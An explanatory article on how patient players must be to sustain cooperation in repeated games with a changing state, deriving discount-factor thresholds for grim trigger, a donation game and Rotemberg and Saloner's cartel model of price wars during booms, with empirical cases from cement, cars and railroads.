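# How patient players must be to sustain cooperation in repeated games with a changing state

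## How a discount-factor threshold is derived

A repeated game models people, firms or countries that face the same kind of choice repeatedly and can see what the others did before. Economists use such games to explain how cooperation can last where no court enforces it. A player who cheats gains something today but may lose the others' cooperation from tomorrow on. Whether the loss outweighs the gain depends on how much the player values future payoffs. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to a payoff one period later. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now. For many ways of cooperating, there is a threshold, δ*, which is the lowest value at or above which no player gains by cheating.

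In the simplest models every period is the same, but in practice conditions change. Cartels go through booms and slumps, farmers have good and bad harvests, and fish stocks grow and shrink. The state is the condition of the environment in a given period. It affects payoffs, and players see it before they act unless a model specifies otherwise. When the state changes, the gain from cheating usually changes too, and so may the value of the cooperation that cheating puts at risk. A player who does better by cooperating in an average year can therefore still gain by cheating in an unusual one. The arithmetic is easiest to follow starting with a game in which the state never changes.

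### A game that never changes

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each decide whether to confess. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but if both confess, both are worse off than if both had kept silent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*). In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), each player gets 3 if both cooperate (stay silent) and 1 if both defect (confess). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the game is played only once, both players defect.

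Suppose the same two players meet repeatedly with no fixed last round. The lecture chapter *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that if both knew which round was the last, neither would cooperate in it. Neither would then have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. With no fixed last round, a player who receives 3 in every round values the stream at 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ).

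The discount factor can include the chance that the game continues. Someone who values a payoff next year at 0.95 times the same payoff today, and who sees a 10% chance that the relationship will have ended by then, has δ = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Experimenters rely on this interpretation. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) tests AI agents on five repeated games in which a random draw after each round decides whether play continues, and the continuation probability serves as the discount factor.

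Grim trigger is a blunt way to deter cheating. Players cooperate until anyone deviates, then play a non-cooperative equilibrium of the one-shot game for ever. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) is the classic source. In the game above, two players who follow grim trigger earn 3/(1 − δ) each. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperation is worth 5.0 and defection 5.67 at δ = 0.4, compared with 7.5 and 6.5 at δ = 0.6. The two are equal at δ = 0.5, so that is the threshold.

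The general formula separates two quantities. The temptation g is the immediate gain from the best deviation, here 5 − 3 = 2. The loss ℓ is what a player gives up in each period of punishment, here 3 − 1 = 2. Cheating does not pay if

g ≤ δℓ + δ²ℓ + δ³ℓ + … = δℓ/(1 − δ),

and solving for δ gives

δ* = g/(g + ℓ).

The threshold is therefore one half when the temptation equals the per-period loss, and three quarters when the temptation is three times the loss. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, writes the same condition more compactly by rescaling payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and lone defection is worth 1. The threshold is then 1 − r, where r is the rescaled payoff from mutual cooperation.

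Players may differ in patience. In his thesis, *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, Maor (2010) notes that grim trigger is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma only if each player's own discount factor meets the threshold, so cooperation under grim trigger depends on the least patient player. He then studies the case where neither player knows the other's discount factor. The calculations below assume a common δ that everyone knows.

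### Why one deviation at a time is enough

The comparison above considered only one departure from grim trigger, made at the start. A player could deviate in many other ways, such as cheating in round 7 or in every third round. The threats also need checking, because a threat deters cheating only if players would want to carry it out.

The standard is subgame-perfect equilibrium, a strategy profile (one complete plan for each player) from which no player gains by deviating after any history, including histories that would never occur if both players followed their plans. Grim trigger meets this standard during punishment because defecting is each player's best reply once both expect defection forever.

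A player can deviate from a strategy in endless ways, but it is enough to check one-shot deviations, in which the player departs from the strategy in a single period and then follows it again. If no one-shot deviation is profitable after any history, no other deviation is either. Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, traces this result to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming and gives a short proof. Suppose some more complicated deviation were profitable. Discounting makes payoffs in the distant future almost negligible, so the player could also profit by copying that deviation for a large but finite number of periods and then returning to the original strategy. The last departure in this finite version brings no gain, by assumption, so removing it leaves the deviation profitable. Repeating this step removes the departures from last to first until only one remains.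 That one must still be profitable, which contradicts the assumption. The argument also holds with chance events if payoffs are read as expected payoffs, so the principle applies to games with a changing state.

Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, shows why the words "after any history" matter. Garrido-Merchán finds that in the game above tit-for-tat becomes a best reply to itself at δ = 2/3, well above grim trigger's 1/2. Below 2/3, a player does better by alternating between defection and cooperation, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − δ²). At δ = 0.6 that comes to 7.81, against 7.5 for steady cooperation. But 2/3 is not a threshold in the sense used here. After both players have just defected, tit-for-tat prescribes defection for ever, worth 1/(1 − δ). A player who cooperates once and then goes back to copying gets 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, worth 5δ/(1 − δ²),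 which is better for every δ above 1/4. Tit-for-tat is therefore never subgame perfect in this game, because at any δ high enough to keep its players cooperating, they would rather not carry out the retaliation it prescribes.

Milder punishments can also be credible, but they require more patience. Suppose players answer a deviation with n rounds of mutual defection and then resume cooperation. The condition becomes 2 ≤ 2(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ). One round of punishment is never enough. Two rounds give a threshold of 0.618, three give 0.544, and longer punishments lower it towards grim trigger's 0.5. In two of the five games in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents*, the experimental code punishes for a limited number of rounds, while the closed-form thresholds assume permanent punishment because the algebra is simpler. These thresholds are best read as lower bounds on the patience that the milder strategies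 require. In another of the games, the battle of the sexes, each player's part in the cooperative plan is already the best reply to the other's within the round, so no patience is needed.

A threshold is useful if the strategy profile, once it is an equilibrium, remains one for every higher discount factor δ. Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma meets this condition because δ/(1 − δ) increases with δ. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) requires the same strategy profile to be an equilibrium at all sufficiently high discount factors. One reason is that players often do not know how long their relationship will last, so a profile that is an equilibrium at only one δ is of little use to them.

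### When the state moves

A changing state is exogenous if it moves only by chance or on a schedule, and endogenous if it also responds to what the players do. Games with either kind of state are stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In these games, the current state and actions determine today's payoffs and the probabilities of tomorrow's state. The derivation here is for exogenous states. When actions change the state, cheating alters tomorrow's state as well as tomorrow's behaviour, and the punishment path has to account for that.

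Fix a profile, and suppose that any deviation leads to permanent play of the one-shot equilibrium in whatever state arises. Write g(s) for the temptation in state s. Let Vᶜ(s) be a player's expected discounted payoff from a period that opens in state s when cooperation is intact, and Vᵖ(s) the same during punishment. By the one-shot deviation principle the profile is subgame perfect if, for every state s and every player,

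g(s) ≤ δ × E[Vᶜ(s′) − Vᵖ(s′) | s],

where s′ is next period's state. The left-hand side is a gain the player can see and take today. The right-hand side is an expectation, because nobody yet knows what tomorrow will be like. This mismatch is the main thing a changing state adds.

The simplest case has independent states, so that today's state carries no information about tomorrow's. Let ℓ(s) be the payoff a player loses when a period in state s is spent in punishment rather than cooperation, and let ℓ̄ be its average over the states. The future at risk is then worth δℓ̄/(1 − δ) whatever today's state happens to be. Only the left-hand side varies, and the inequality holds everywhere if it holds where the temptation is greatest:

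δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g_max/ℓ̄, so that δ* = g_max/(g_max + ℓ̄).

The threshold depends on the average loss and the maximum temptation. Variation in the loss averages out, so only variation in the temptation moves the threshold away from its value in the constant game.

If today's state does carry information about tomorrow's, the same condition takes a matrix form. Let P be the table of transition probabilities, with one row for each current state, and stack the temptations and losses of all states into columns g and ℓ. The column D of differences Vᶜ − Vᵖ satisfies D = ℓ + δPD, because the value at risk is this period's loss plus the discounted value at risk next period. Solving gives D = (I − δP)⁻¹ℓ, where I is the identity matrix, and the profile is an equilibrium if

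g ≤ δP(I − δP)⁻¹ℓ

holds in every row. When no state has a negative loss, the right-hand side rises with δ, so each row has its own minimum δ and the threshold is the largest of these minima. The state that produces it is the binding state. With independent states it is always the one with the greatest temptation. With persistent states it may instead be one that tends to be followed by periods in which there is little cooperation to lose.

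One bad state determines the threshold, even if it is rare, because players must be willing to follow an equilibrium in every state. A player who meets the bad state knows that it has arrived, so its rarity is no reason to pass up the gain from deviating, and the other players can foresee this. A profile that prescribes cooperation in that state is therefore not an equilibrium, however well it would work in the remaining states.

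*The sustainability of contribution norms with income dynamics* (Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado, 2025) carries out this calculation for a group whose members share income. Members move at random between fixed income levels. With two members, each stays at the same level with probability 1 − m/2, where m measures mobility. A norm sets the share of income that members at each level should pay into a common pot, and after any breach nobody pays again. The paper looks for the lowest δ at which this one profile is subgame perfect, without trying to describe every equilibrium. It finds that the incentive inequality of whoever is richest at the time determines this threshold. If m = 0, the richest member stays richest forever and would do better without the pot, so ℓ is negative in every future period and no δ below 1 is enough. The paper ranks members by how much they would get from deviating,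 but the threshold depends on the gap between deviating and cooperating. The two rankings must agree if everybody pools their whole income, because cooperation is then worth the same to all, and the written proof covers that case. For other norms, the ranking alone is not enough to show that the richest member determines the threshold.

### A donation game with a varying cost

The threshold can be derived in full for a simple donation game, in which each of two players can give the other a benefit b = 4 at a cost c. In each period, c is 1 or 3 with equal probability, independently of past periods. The cost is the same for both players, and they see it before choosing whether to give. A player who gives nothing saves the cost and still receives whatever the other gives, so neither player would give in a one-period game, and the punishment payoff is 0.

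The first best is the outcome that maximises the players' joint payoff, ignoring incentives to cheat. Here both players always give, since the benefit of 4 exceeds even the high cost. Each then nets 3 when the cost is low and 1 when it is high, for an average of 2.

In the profile considered here, both players always give, and grim trigger punishes any deviation. A player who deviates saves the cost of giving, which is 1 in a cheap period and 3 in a costly one, but loses an average of 2 in every later period. Deviating is therefore unprofitable in a costly period if 3 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.6, and in a cheap period if 1 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/3. Both conditions must hold, so the costly state sets the threshold at δ* = 0.6.

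If the cost were always 2, the temptation would be 2, the average loss would still be 2, and the threshold would be 0.5. Replacing the varying cost with its average would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that players with δ between 0.5 and 0.6 can sustain cooperation. For example, at δ = 0.5, giving in a costly period yields 1 now plus 2 in discounted future payoffs, a total of 3, while withholding yields 4.

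The threshold is higher because the cost varies and players see it before they decide. If they had to decide before learning the cost, the temptation would be the expected cost, 2, and the threshold would return to 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the cost stayed at 2 while the benefit moved between 3 and 5, because the temptation would never change.

Players who are not patient enough for full cooperation may still sustain what economists call partial cooperation, an outcome better than non-cooperation but short of the first best. For example, they can agree to give only when the cost is 1. Withholding in a costly period is then part of the plan and triggers no punishment. The average payoff falls to ½ × 3 = 1.5, 75% of the first best, but the largest temptation also falls, to 1. The condition 1 ≤ 1.5δ/(1 − δ) gives δ* = 0.4.

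The reduction in the threshold is most striking when the bad state is rare. Suppose the cost is 3 in one period out of a hundred. Full cooperation then needs δ ≥ 0.502. Excusing everyone from cooperating in the costly periods lowers the threshold to 0.252 and still yields 99.7% of the first best.

When cheap and costly periods are again equally likely, players of intermediate patience have a better arrangement. Both give in cheap periods, and in costly periods they take strict turns, so that only one gives each time. A costly period then produces a joint surplus of 4 − 3 = 1 instead of 2. The average payoff per player is ½ × 3 + ½ × ½ = 1.75, or 87.5% of the first best.

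The threshold takes more work here because the players are in different positions. Let A be the value, before the period's cost is known, to the player whose turn it is to give in the next costly period, and B the value to the player who will receive. Then

A = ½(3 + δA) + ½(−3 + δB),

B = ½(3 + δB) + ½(4 + δA).

Subtracting the first line from the second gives B − A = 3.5, and adding them gives A + B = 3.5/(1 − δ). Hence A = 1.75δ/(1 − δ) and B = 1.75(2 − δ)/(1 − δ). A player who gives in the high-cost state gives up 3 and moves into the receiving position, so the condition is 3 ≤ δB. This rearranges to 1.75δ² − 6.5δ + 3 ≤ 0, which holds for δ above about 0.540. The low-cost state also needs a check, because the player who gives next has a lower continuation value. The condition there is 1 ≤ δA, which holds for δ above about 0.522 and so does not bind.

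Taking turns requires less patience than full cooperation, even though it produces less surplus, because of the order in which players give. A player who gives in a costly period knows that the other player will give in the next one, so the reward for giving comes early. If a coin toss chose the giver in each costly period instead, the average payoff would still be 1.75, but the early reward would be gone. The condition would be 3 ≤ 1.75δ/(1 − δ), and the threshold would be 0.632, higher than for full cooperation.

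| Profile | δ* | Average payoff per player | Share of first best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever gives | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Both give in cheap periods only | 0.40 | 1.5 | 75% |
| Both give in cheap periods, strict turns in costly ones | 0.54 | 1.75 | 87.5% |
| Both always give | 0.60 | 2 | 100% |

Each threshold belongs to a particular profile, so how patient players must be to cooperate in this game depends on which profile they use. Among the profiles in the table, the best attainable share of the first best rises in steps as δ grows, from 0% when δ is below 0.4 to 75%, then 87.5%, and finally 100%.

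The steps arise because players must donate in full or not at all. Suppose instead that in costly periods they can give a fraction x of a donation, at a cost of 3x for a benefit of 4x, while in cheap periods they still give in full. The condition in costly periods becomes 3x ≤ δ(1.5 + 0.5x)/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.375, the largest sustainable x is one third, which yields 83% of the first best, and the cheap-state condition just holds. At δ = 0.5, players can sustain x = 0.6, which yields 90%. The largest sustainable x then rises smoothly to 1 at δ = 0.6. Scaling cooperation down when temptation is high loses less surplus than suspending it.

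Taking turns creates a conflict that the averages in the table do not show. The player who gives first earns a discounted payoff of (1 − δ)A = 1.75δ per period, or about 0.96 at δ = 0.55. Giving only in cheap periods would earn that player 1.5. The first giver would therefore prefer this less efficient arrangement for all δ from 0.54 to 0.6, the range where strict turns give the highest joint payoff in the table. A single coin toss at the start to decide who gives first would restore an expected payoff of 1.75 for both players. Without such a device, the players have to settle the order through play itself. Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, study a turn-taking strategy in which the players randomise independently.

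### Possible, but not selected

At δ = 0.7 every profile in the table is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, including the first, in which neither player ever gives. A player who gave would lower their own payoff without changing what the other player does, so this profile is an equilibrium at any δ. Raising δ past a threshold adds an equilibrium without removing the others.

The non-cooperative equilibrium is also the only one possible when players use Markov strategies, which depend only on the current state and not on past actions. If the state is exogenous, a player's action today cannot affect what such a partner does later, so each period is a one-shot game. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point for repeated games without a state, and adds that patient players have so many equilibria that we learn almost nothing from knowing that two players have reached one. Folk theorems such as Fudenberg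 and Maskin's state precisely how wide the range of equilibria is.

Kaplan and Ruffle (2011), in *Which Way to Cooperate*, tested which equilibrium people choose in an experiment with something close to a varying cost. In each round, two players each privately drew a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to enter or stay out. A lone entrant earned the number drawn. If both entered, each earned a third of their own number, and staying out earned nothing. Entering is always better for a player in a single round, but the pair does best if only one enters. The two could cooperate by alternating, or by a cutoff rule under which each entered only on high numbers. In the infinitely repeated game, alternation requires a discount factor of at least 0.679. Partners can enforce the cutoff rules if they learn each other's numbers after the round. These rules require a discount factor of at least about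 0.60 if players stay out only on a 1, 0.732 if they stay out on 1 and 2, and 0.873 if they stay out on 1, 2 and 3.

Unlike in the donation game, the more efficient strategy here requires less patience. Alternation earns a pair an average of 3 per round, compared with 2.88 for the middle cutoff, and has the lower threshold. Even so, of the 62 subjects who learned their partner's number after each round, 39 behaved most like followers of the middle cutoff, and only one pair alternated.

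When Kaplan and Ruffle then added 100 to every number, at least 95% of those who cooperated took turns. With the new payoffs, the discount-factor threshold for alternation drops to about 0.51, while the cutoff rules that still beat constant entry need more than 0.91. The experiment cannot show whether the thresholds or the payoffs caused the switch, because both moved in favor of alternation, which now earns a pair 103 per round, compared with about 77 for the best cutoff rule. The subjects also knew that the game would last 80 rounds, so strictly speaking the only equilibrium was to enter every time.

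To remove uncertainty about the partner's strategy, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots that they knew followed grim trigger. Cooperation in the first round rose with the continuation probability, as the theory implies, but was higher overall than predicted. Some subjects defected after a spell of cooperation. Others went back to cooperating after they had defected, which is pointless because the robot defects in every round after a subject's first defection.

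Human players are uncertain about what their partner will do, and the threshold formula leaves this uncertainty out. Schaefer, citing experiments from the 1970s onwards, calls the theoretical frontier a poor predictor of actual cooperation. Researchers have had more success with measures that include the payoff of a cooperator whose partner defects, which g/(g + ℓ) omits. The prisoner's dilemma from the beginning of the section shows how this payoff matters. Suppose a player believes that the partner follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. At the threshold, δ = 0.5, following grim trigger is worthwhile only if p = 1. At δ = 0.6 it is worthwhile if p is at least 0.5, and at δ = 0.9 if p is at least about 0.06. Lowering the exploited player's payoff from 0 to −4 leaves the threshold at 0.5, but at δ = 0.6 it raises the minimum p from 0.5 to 0.83.

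## A cartel facing independent demand shocks

Firms that sell the same product earn more if they all keep their prices up, yet each can win customers by undercutting the rest. The threat of a price war holds the cartel together. The state here is demand, which swings with the business cycle. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1984) argued that the temptation to cheat is greatest in a boom, so a cartel may have to lower its prices just when demand is strongest. This contradicted the traditional view, given in Frederic Scherer's 1980 textbook, that price cutting is worst in slumps, when firms with high fixed costs are desperate for business. Rotemberg and Saloner's paper was published in 1986 as *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*.

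### When the monopoly price is sustainable

In the model, N identical firms produce at the same constant marginal cost. At the start of each period they see the level of demand, which is independent of past demand, and then set their prices simultaneously. The firm with the lowest price serves the whole market, and firms that tie for the lowest price share it equally. All prices then become public. If the firms met only once, they would price at marginal cost and earn no profit, since a rival could gain by slightly undercutting any higher price. In the repeated game, if a firm undercuts the cartel's price, all firms punish it by pricing at marginal cost forever after.

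Let Π(s) be the industry's profit at the monopoly price when demand is in state s. Each of the N firms earns Π(s)/N if it keeps to the agreement. If one firm undercuts the others slightly, it takes the whole market and earns almost Π(s). Its gain from undercutting is therefore about (N − 1)Π(s)/N, which is proportional to industry profit.

The punishment does not rise with it, because demand is independent over time. If Π̄ is the average monopoly profit, the loss is worth δΠ̄/((1 − δ)N) in every state. The binding state is therefore the one with the highest profit, Π_max, and the N in the denominators cancels:

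δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (N − 1) × Π_max/Π̄.

With constant demand, the ratio of peak profit to average profit, Π_max/Π̄, is 1 and the threshold is 1 − 1/N. Ellison (2022) also shows this in the lecture slides *Dynamic Competition*. Two firms need δ ≥ 0.5 and ten need δ ≥ 0.9. Fluctuating demand raises the threshold by raising Π_max/Π̄.

No other strategy profile can sustain full collusion with less patience. A firm can always secure zero profit, so no punishment is harsher than pricing at cost forever. Dividing the market unequally or taking turns to serve it does not help either. In a boom, each of the N firms could earn Π_max by deviating alone, so their deviation profits sum to NΠ_max, while their profits from cooperating sum to only Π_max however they share the market. Adding up their incentive conditions therefore gives the same inequality, (N − 1)Π_max ≤ δΠ̄/(1 − δ), for any equilibrium that earns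 the full monopoly profit in every period.

### The best a less patient cartel can do

Firms below this threshold need not give up. They can choose any price between cost and the monopoly price, and a lower price in a boom leaves less for a cheat to steal. Let R(s) be the industry profit that the firms aim for in state s. The incentive condition becomes

R(s) ≤ k, where k = δ/(1 − δ) × E[R]/(N − 1).

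The right-hand side is the same in every state, so the cartel faces a single cap on profit. Its best policy is to charge the monopoly price whenever Π(s) is below the cap and otherwise to lower the price until profit equals k. But k depends on average profit, which depends in turn on k. The cap therefore has to solve

k = δ/(1 − δ) × E[min(Π(s), k)]/(N − 1).

This is a fixed point because the profits the firms expect to earn are just large enough to deter cheating on those same profits. The cutoff is the demand level at which Π(s) = k. Below it, the cartel behaves like a monopolist. Above it, industry profit stays at k however strong demand becomes, and since more customers would buy at any given price, the price must fall as demand rises.

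One solution is always k = 0, which is permanent competition. A positive solution exists only if δ is at least 1 − 1/N, which is also the threshold under constant demand. Below that level, scaling down all profits does not make collusion sustainable, because it shrinks the temptation to cheat and the punishment in the same proportion.

Rotemberg and Saloner give two conditions for an interior cutoff, and both follow from this derivation. The number of firms must be less than 1 + δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ > 1 − 1/N. The ratio Π_max/Π̄ must also exceed δ/((1 − δ)(N − 1)), which means that full collusion fails at peak demand. Together, the conditions give the range of δ in which the cartel colludes partly. There is only one cutoff, although the paper allows for several and selects the highest. The difference between the two sides of the incentive condition at a candidate cutoff k, (N − 1)k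 − δE[min(Π, k)]/(1 − δ), is negative at the lowest demand level. It may fall at first as k rises, but once it starts to rise it keeps rising, so it crosses zero once.

For example, if monopoly profit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the cutoff for two firms is 4 − 2/δ. At δ = 0.55, they can charge the monopoly price only when monopoly profit is below 0.36. The cutoff rises to 0.67 at δ = 0.6, and from δ = 2/3 they can charge the monopoly price at every level of demand.

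### A duopoly with booms and slumps

Suppose booms and slumps are equally likely, and two firms could earn a joint monopoly profit of 3 in a boom and 1 in a slump. Average monopoly profit is 2, so full collusion requires δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3/2, or δ ≥ 0.6. Any collusion at all requires δ ≥ 0.5.

For δ between these values, the slump profit stays at 1 and the boom profit k satisfies k = δ/(1 − δ) × (k + 1)/2, which gives k = δ/(2 − 3δ). At δ = 0.55, the boom profit is 0.55/0.35, or about 1.57. Average profit is then 1.29, or 64% of the monopoly level.

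To find the prices that correspond to these profits, suppose production costs nothing and buyers take A − p units at price p, where A is 2 in a slump and 3.46 in a boom. The monopoly price is then 1 in a slump and 1.73 in a boom, giving profits of 1 and 3.

| δ | Boom profit | Average profit, share of monopoly level | Boom price | Slump price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
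| 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.32 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 1.57 | 64% | 0.54 | 1 |
| 0.58 | 2.23 | 81% | 0.85 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 2.57 | 89% | 1.07 | 1 |
| 0.60 and above | 3.00 | 100% | 1.73 | 1 |

With these demand curves, the boom price falls below the slump price only if δ is less than about 0.587. At δ = 0.55 the boom price is about half the slump price. At δ = 0.59 it is higher than the slump price, although the cartel still has to cut it well below the monopoly level. As Ellison explains in a lecture, when the monopoly price rises with demand, the cartel starts its cut from a higher level. A boom price above the slump price is therefore not evidence against the theory. A test has to compare the cartel's price with what a monopolist would have charged.

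The percentages in the table measure efficiency for the firms only. The first best is the monopoly outcome because the players are the sellers. Buyers are better off when collusion fails. In a boom at δ = 0.55, the firms earn 1.43 less than a monopolist would, and buyers gain 2.78 because they pay less and buy more.

Rotemberg and Saloner concluded, uncomfortably for economic policy, that firms in such industries might collude all the time if demand for their products were steady. In the duopoly, firms with δ = 0.55 could earn the full monopoly profit, instead of 64% of it, if demand were steady and worth 2 per period.

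Rare booms make full collusion harder still. If booms occur in one period out of a hundred, the average profit drops to 1.02 while the profit in a boom remains 3, and the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.746. But firms that fall short of this threshold lose little profit. At δ = 0.55, they can keep the monopoly price in slumps, cut it in booms, and still earn 98% of the monopoly profit.

The cartel in this model never has a price war in the ordinary sense, because the firms cut prices by plan and nobody cheats. Rotemberg and Saloner also consider firms that can choose only between the monopoly price and the competitive price. Prices then fall to the competitive level in booms, and the firms return to collusion when demand drops. This arrangement works better when booms are rare. In the duopoly with equally likely states, firms that collude only in slumps earn an average of 0.5 and need δ ≥ 2/3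 to sustain the arrangement. They must be more patient than under full collusion, because competing in booms removes three quarters of the future profit that deters cheating. With one boom in a hundred periods, the same plan requires only δ ≥ 0.503 and yields 97% of the monopoly profit.

### Other kinds of competition

The result is strongest when one firm can take the whole market with a tiny price cut. Often a firm cannot, and a boom may then have a weaker or even opposite effect.

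When firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price, a firm that cheats by expanding output can no longer take its rivals' sales, because they go on producing as planned. The punishment is also milder, because firms still earn some profit in the one-shot equilibrium, known as the Cournot equilibrium. Rotemberg and Saloner show that with linear demand and linear marginal costs, the temptation to cheat still rises with demand. In their numerical example, the cartel's price keeps rising in booms, but once demand passes a certain level, the gap between it and the monopoly price widens.

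In the duopoly above, with the same demand curves and quantity competition, full collusion requires a δ of at least 0.529 if demand is constant and 0.628 if it varies. At δ = 0.55 the cartel can still charge 1.64 in a boom, against a monopoly price of 1.73, so the price war in booms shrinks to a discount of about 5%, and the cartel earns 99.8% of the monopoly profit. Some collusion is sustainable at any positive δ. If both firms produce slightly less than in the Cournot equilibrium, each gains roughly in proportion to the cut, while the gain from cheating grows only with the square of the cut.

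Under quantity competition, the temptation to cheat can even fall in a boom. Rotemberg and Saloner give an example in which higher demand adds the same number of sales at every price and the collusive price stays the same. A firm that expands output gains as many extra sales as it would in a slump, but it accepts the resulting lower price on more existing sales.

Rising marginal costs also reduce the temptation to undercut rivals, because a firm does not want to serve customers who cost it more than they pay. If marginal costs rise steeply enough, a bigger boom at an unchanged price raises the profit from cooperating but not the profit from cheating. In the paper's example with five firms and linearly rising marginal costs, the cartel's price rises with demand, then falls, and starts to rise again at very high demand.

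Fixed capacity limits can reverse the result, making the slump the binding state. Suppose again that two firms have no production costs, but that each buyer will pay up to 1 for one unit, with three buyers in a boom and one in a slump. Each firm can serve at most 1.5 units per period. In a boom, both firms sell all they can make at a price of 1, so they gain nothing by undercutting and need no agreement. In a slump, either firm could serve the whole market, so the temptation to undercut is 0.5. A price war costs each firm 0.5 in every slump and nothing in booms, an average of 0.25 per period. The threshold is therefore 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3. *Industry Structure and Pricing over the Business Cycle* (Spiegel and Stahl, 2014) summarises a related argument by Robert Staiger and Frank Wolak, in which firms choose capacity before they learn demand. Collusion then tends to break down when demand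 is low and capacity stands idle.

Private information about costs matters less. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2002), in *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, study firms whose costs change each period and are known only to the firm itself. Patient firms do best with a single rigid price, whatever their costs. Less patient firms may have to let a firm with low costs charge less, because it has the most to gain from undercutting. When the model also includes public demand shocks, these price cuts may occur only in booms, so the boom effect remains.

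### Price wars caused by demand that nobody sees

The firms in Rotemberg and Saloner's model see both demand and each other's prices. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members cannot tell a fall in demand from cheating by a rival. In their model, bad demand shocks set off real price wars.

Ellison's slides give a simple version with two firms. In each period there is a probability α that demand vanishes. A firm sees its own sales but not its rival's price, so when it sells nothing it does not know whether the market has dried up or the rival has undercut it. If the firms ignored such periods, each could cheat without consequence. Instead they price at cost for T periods whenever either of them sells nothing, and then go back to the monopoly price. Cheating is unprofitable if

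2(1 − α)δ − (1 − 2α)δᵀ⁺¹ ≥ 1.

With α = 0.1 and price wars that never end, collusion requires δ ≥ 0.556, compared with 0.5 if firms could see each other's prices. More patient firms can sustain collusion with shorter wars. At δ = 0.7, wars of three periods are enough, and the cartel earns about 87% of what it would earn without price wars.

In this equilibrium nobody cheats, and every firm knows that low sales came from low demand. The firms must start a price war anyway, because otherwise cheating would be profitable. These wars recur and reduce the cartel's profits. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model the punishment never takes place, and limited patience instead lowers prices in booms. The two mechanisms can operate together. Ellison expects collusion to remain harder in booms when firms also observe each other imperfectly, but whether this leads to lower prices, more frequent price wars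 or both depends on the details.

### Railroads, cars and cement

Rotemberg and Saloner looked for support in three industries. For cement, they compared annual growth in the real price with growth in US gross national product from 1947 to 1981. When the economy grew one percentage point faster, the real price of cement grew about 0.4 to 0.9 points more slowly, depending on the price index and the method. The price rose in the recession years 1954 and 1958 and fell in the recoveries of 1955 and 1959. Since cement output rises and falls with the economy, this pattern fits poorly with the traditional view, which Scherer had illustrated with cement. But the regressions do not control for costs or capacity, so they cannot show that a weaker agreement lowered the price.

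The evidence on cars comes from Timothy Bresnahan's 1981 study of the American industry. A model of competitive pricing fitted the data for 1955, and a model of collusion fitted the data for 1954 and 1956. Car production rose by 45% in 1955, while the economy grew by 7%, and fell by 44% the year after. The timing fits the theory, though this is a single episode.

The most closely studied case is the Joint Executive Committee, a legal cartel of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s. *A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railroads had switched between collusion and competition. Ellison (2022), in a lecture on the study, puts the average rate at about 28 cents per hundred pounds in cooperative weeks and 16 cents in price wars. Changes in cost can hardly explain such sudden drops.

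Rotemberg and Saloner regrouped the data by year. Price wars were most severe in 1881, 1884 and 1885, when the railroads carried between 5.1 and 7.7 million bushels of wheat from Chicago to New York. In the other years they carried between 2.2 and 4.1 million. Low prices may have attracted the extra traffic, so Rotemberg and Saloner also looked at two outside influences on demand, the size of the harvest and the number of days on which ice closed the Great Lakes to competing ships. The lakes were closed longest in 1881 and 1885. They were closed for 58 days in both 1883 and 1884, but only 1884 had a price war. Rotemberg and Saloner attribute the difference to the harvest, which was 12% smaller in 1883. That explanation is hard to reconcile with 1881, which had the smallest harvest of the period and a severe price war. With seven annual observations and two measures of demand, it is easy to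 find a reason why each year did or did not have a price war.

Later work with the weekly data favours Green and Porter's explanation. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, tested both theories and found some support for theirs. He let demand shocks persist from week to week and let the chance of a price war depend on recent events. The estimates in his lecture show that price wars lasted a long time. A cartel that was cooperating had a 97% chance of still cooperating the following week, and one in a price war had only a 7% chance of ending it. Price wars were somewhat more likely to start after one railroad had gained an unusually large share of the traffic, or after total traffic had been unexpectedly high.

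In this industry, a price war that follows high demand fits both Rotemberg and Saloner's theory and the other theory. The cartel's manager, Albert Fink, hired people to count the railcars leaving Chicago, so he knew how much each railroad carried, but he could not see secret discounts. Unusually heavy traffic was therefore a sign that someone might be cutting prices, and a reason to retaliate. We cannot tell from annual totals whether a war started this way or because higher demand made cutting prices more tempting.

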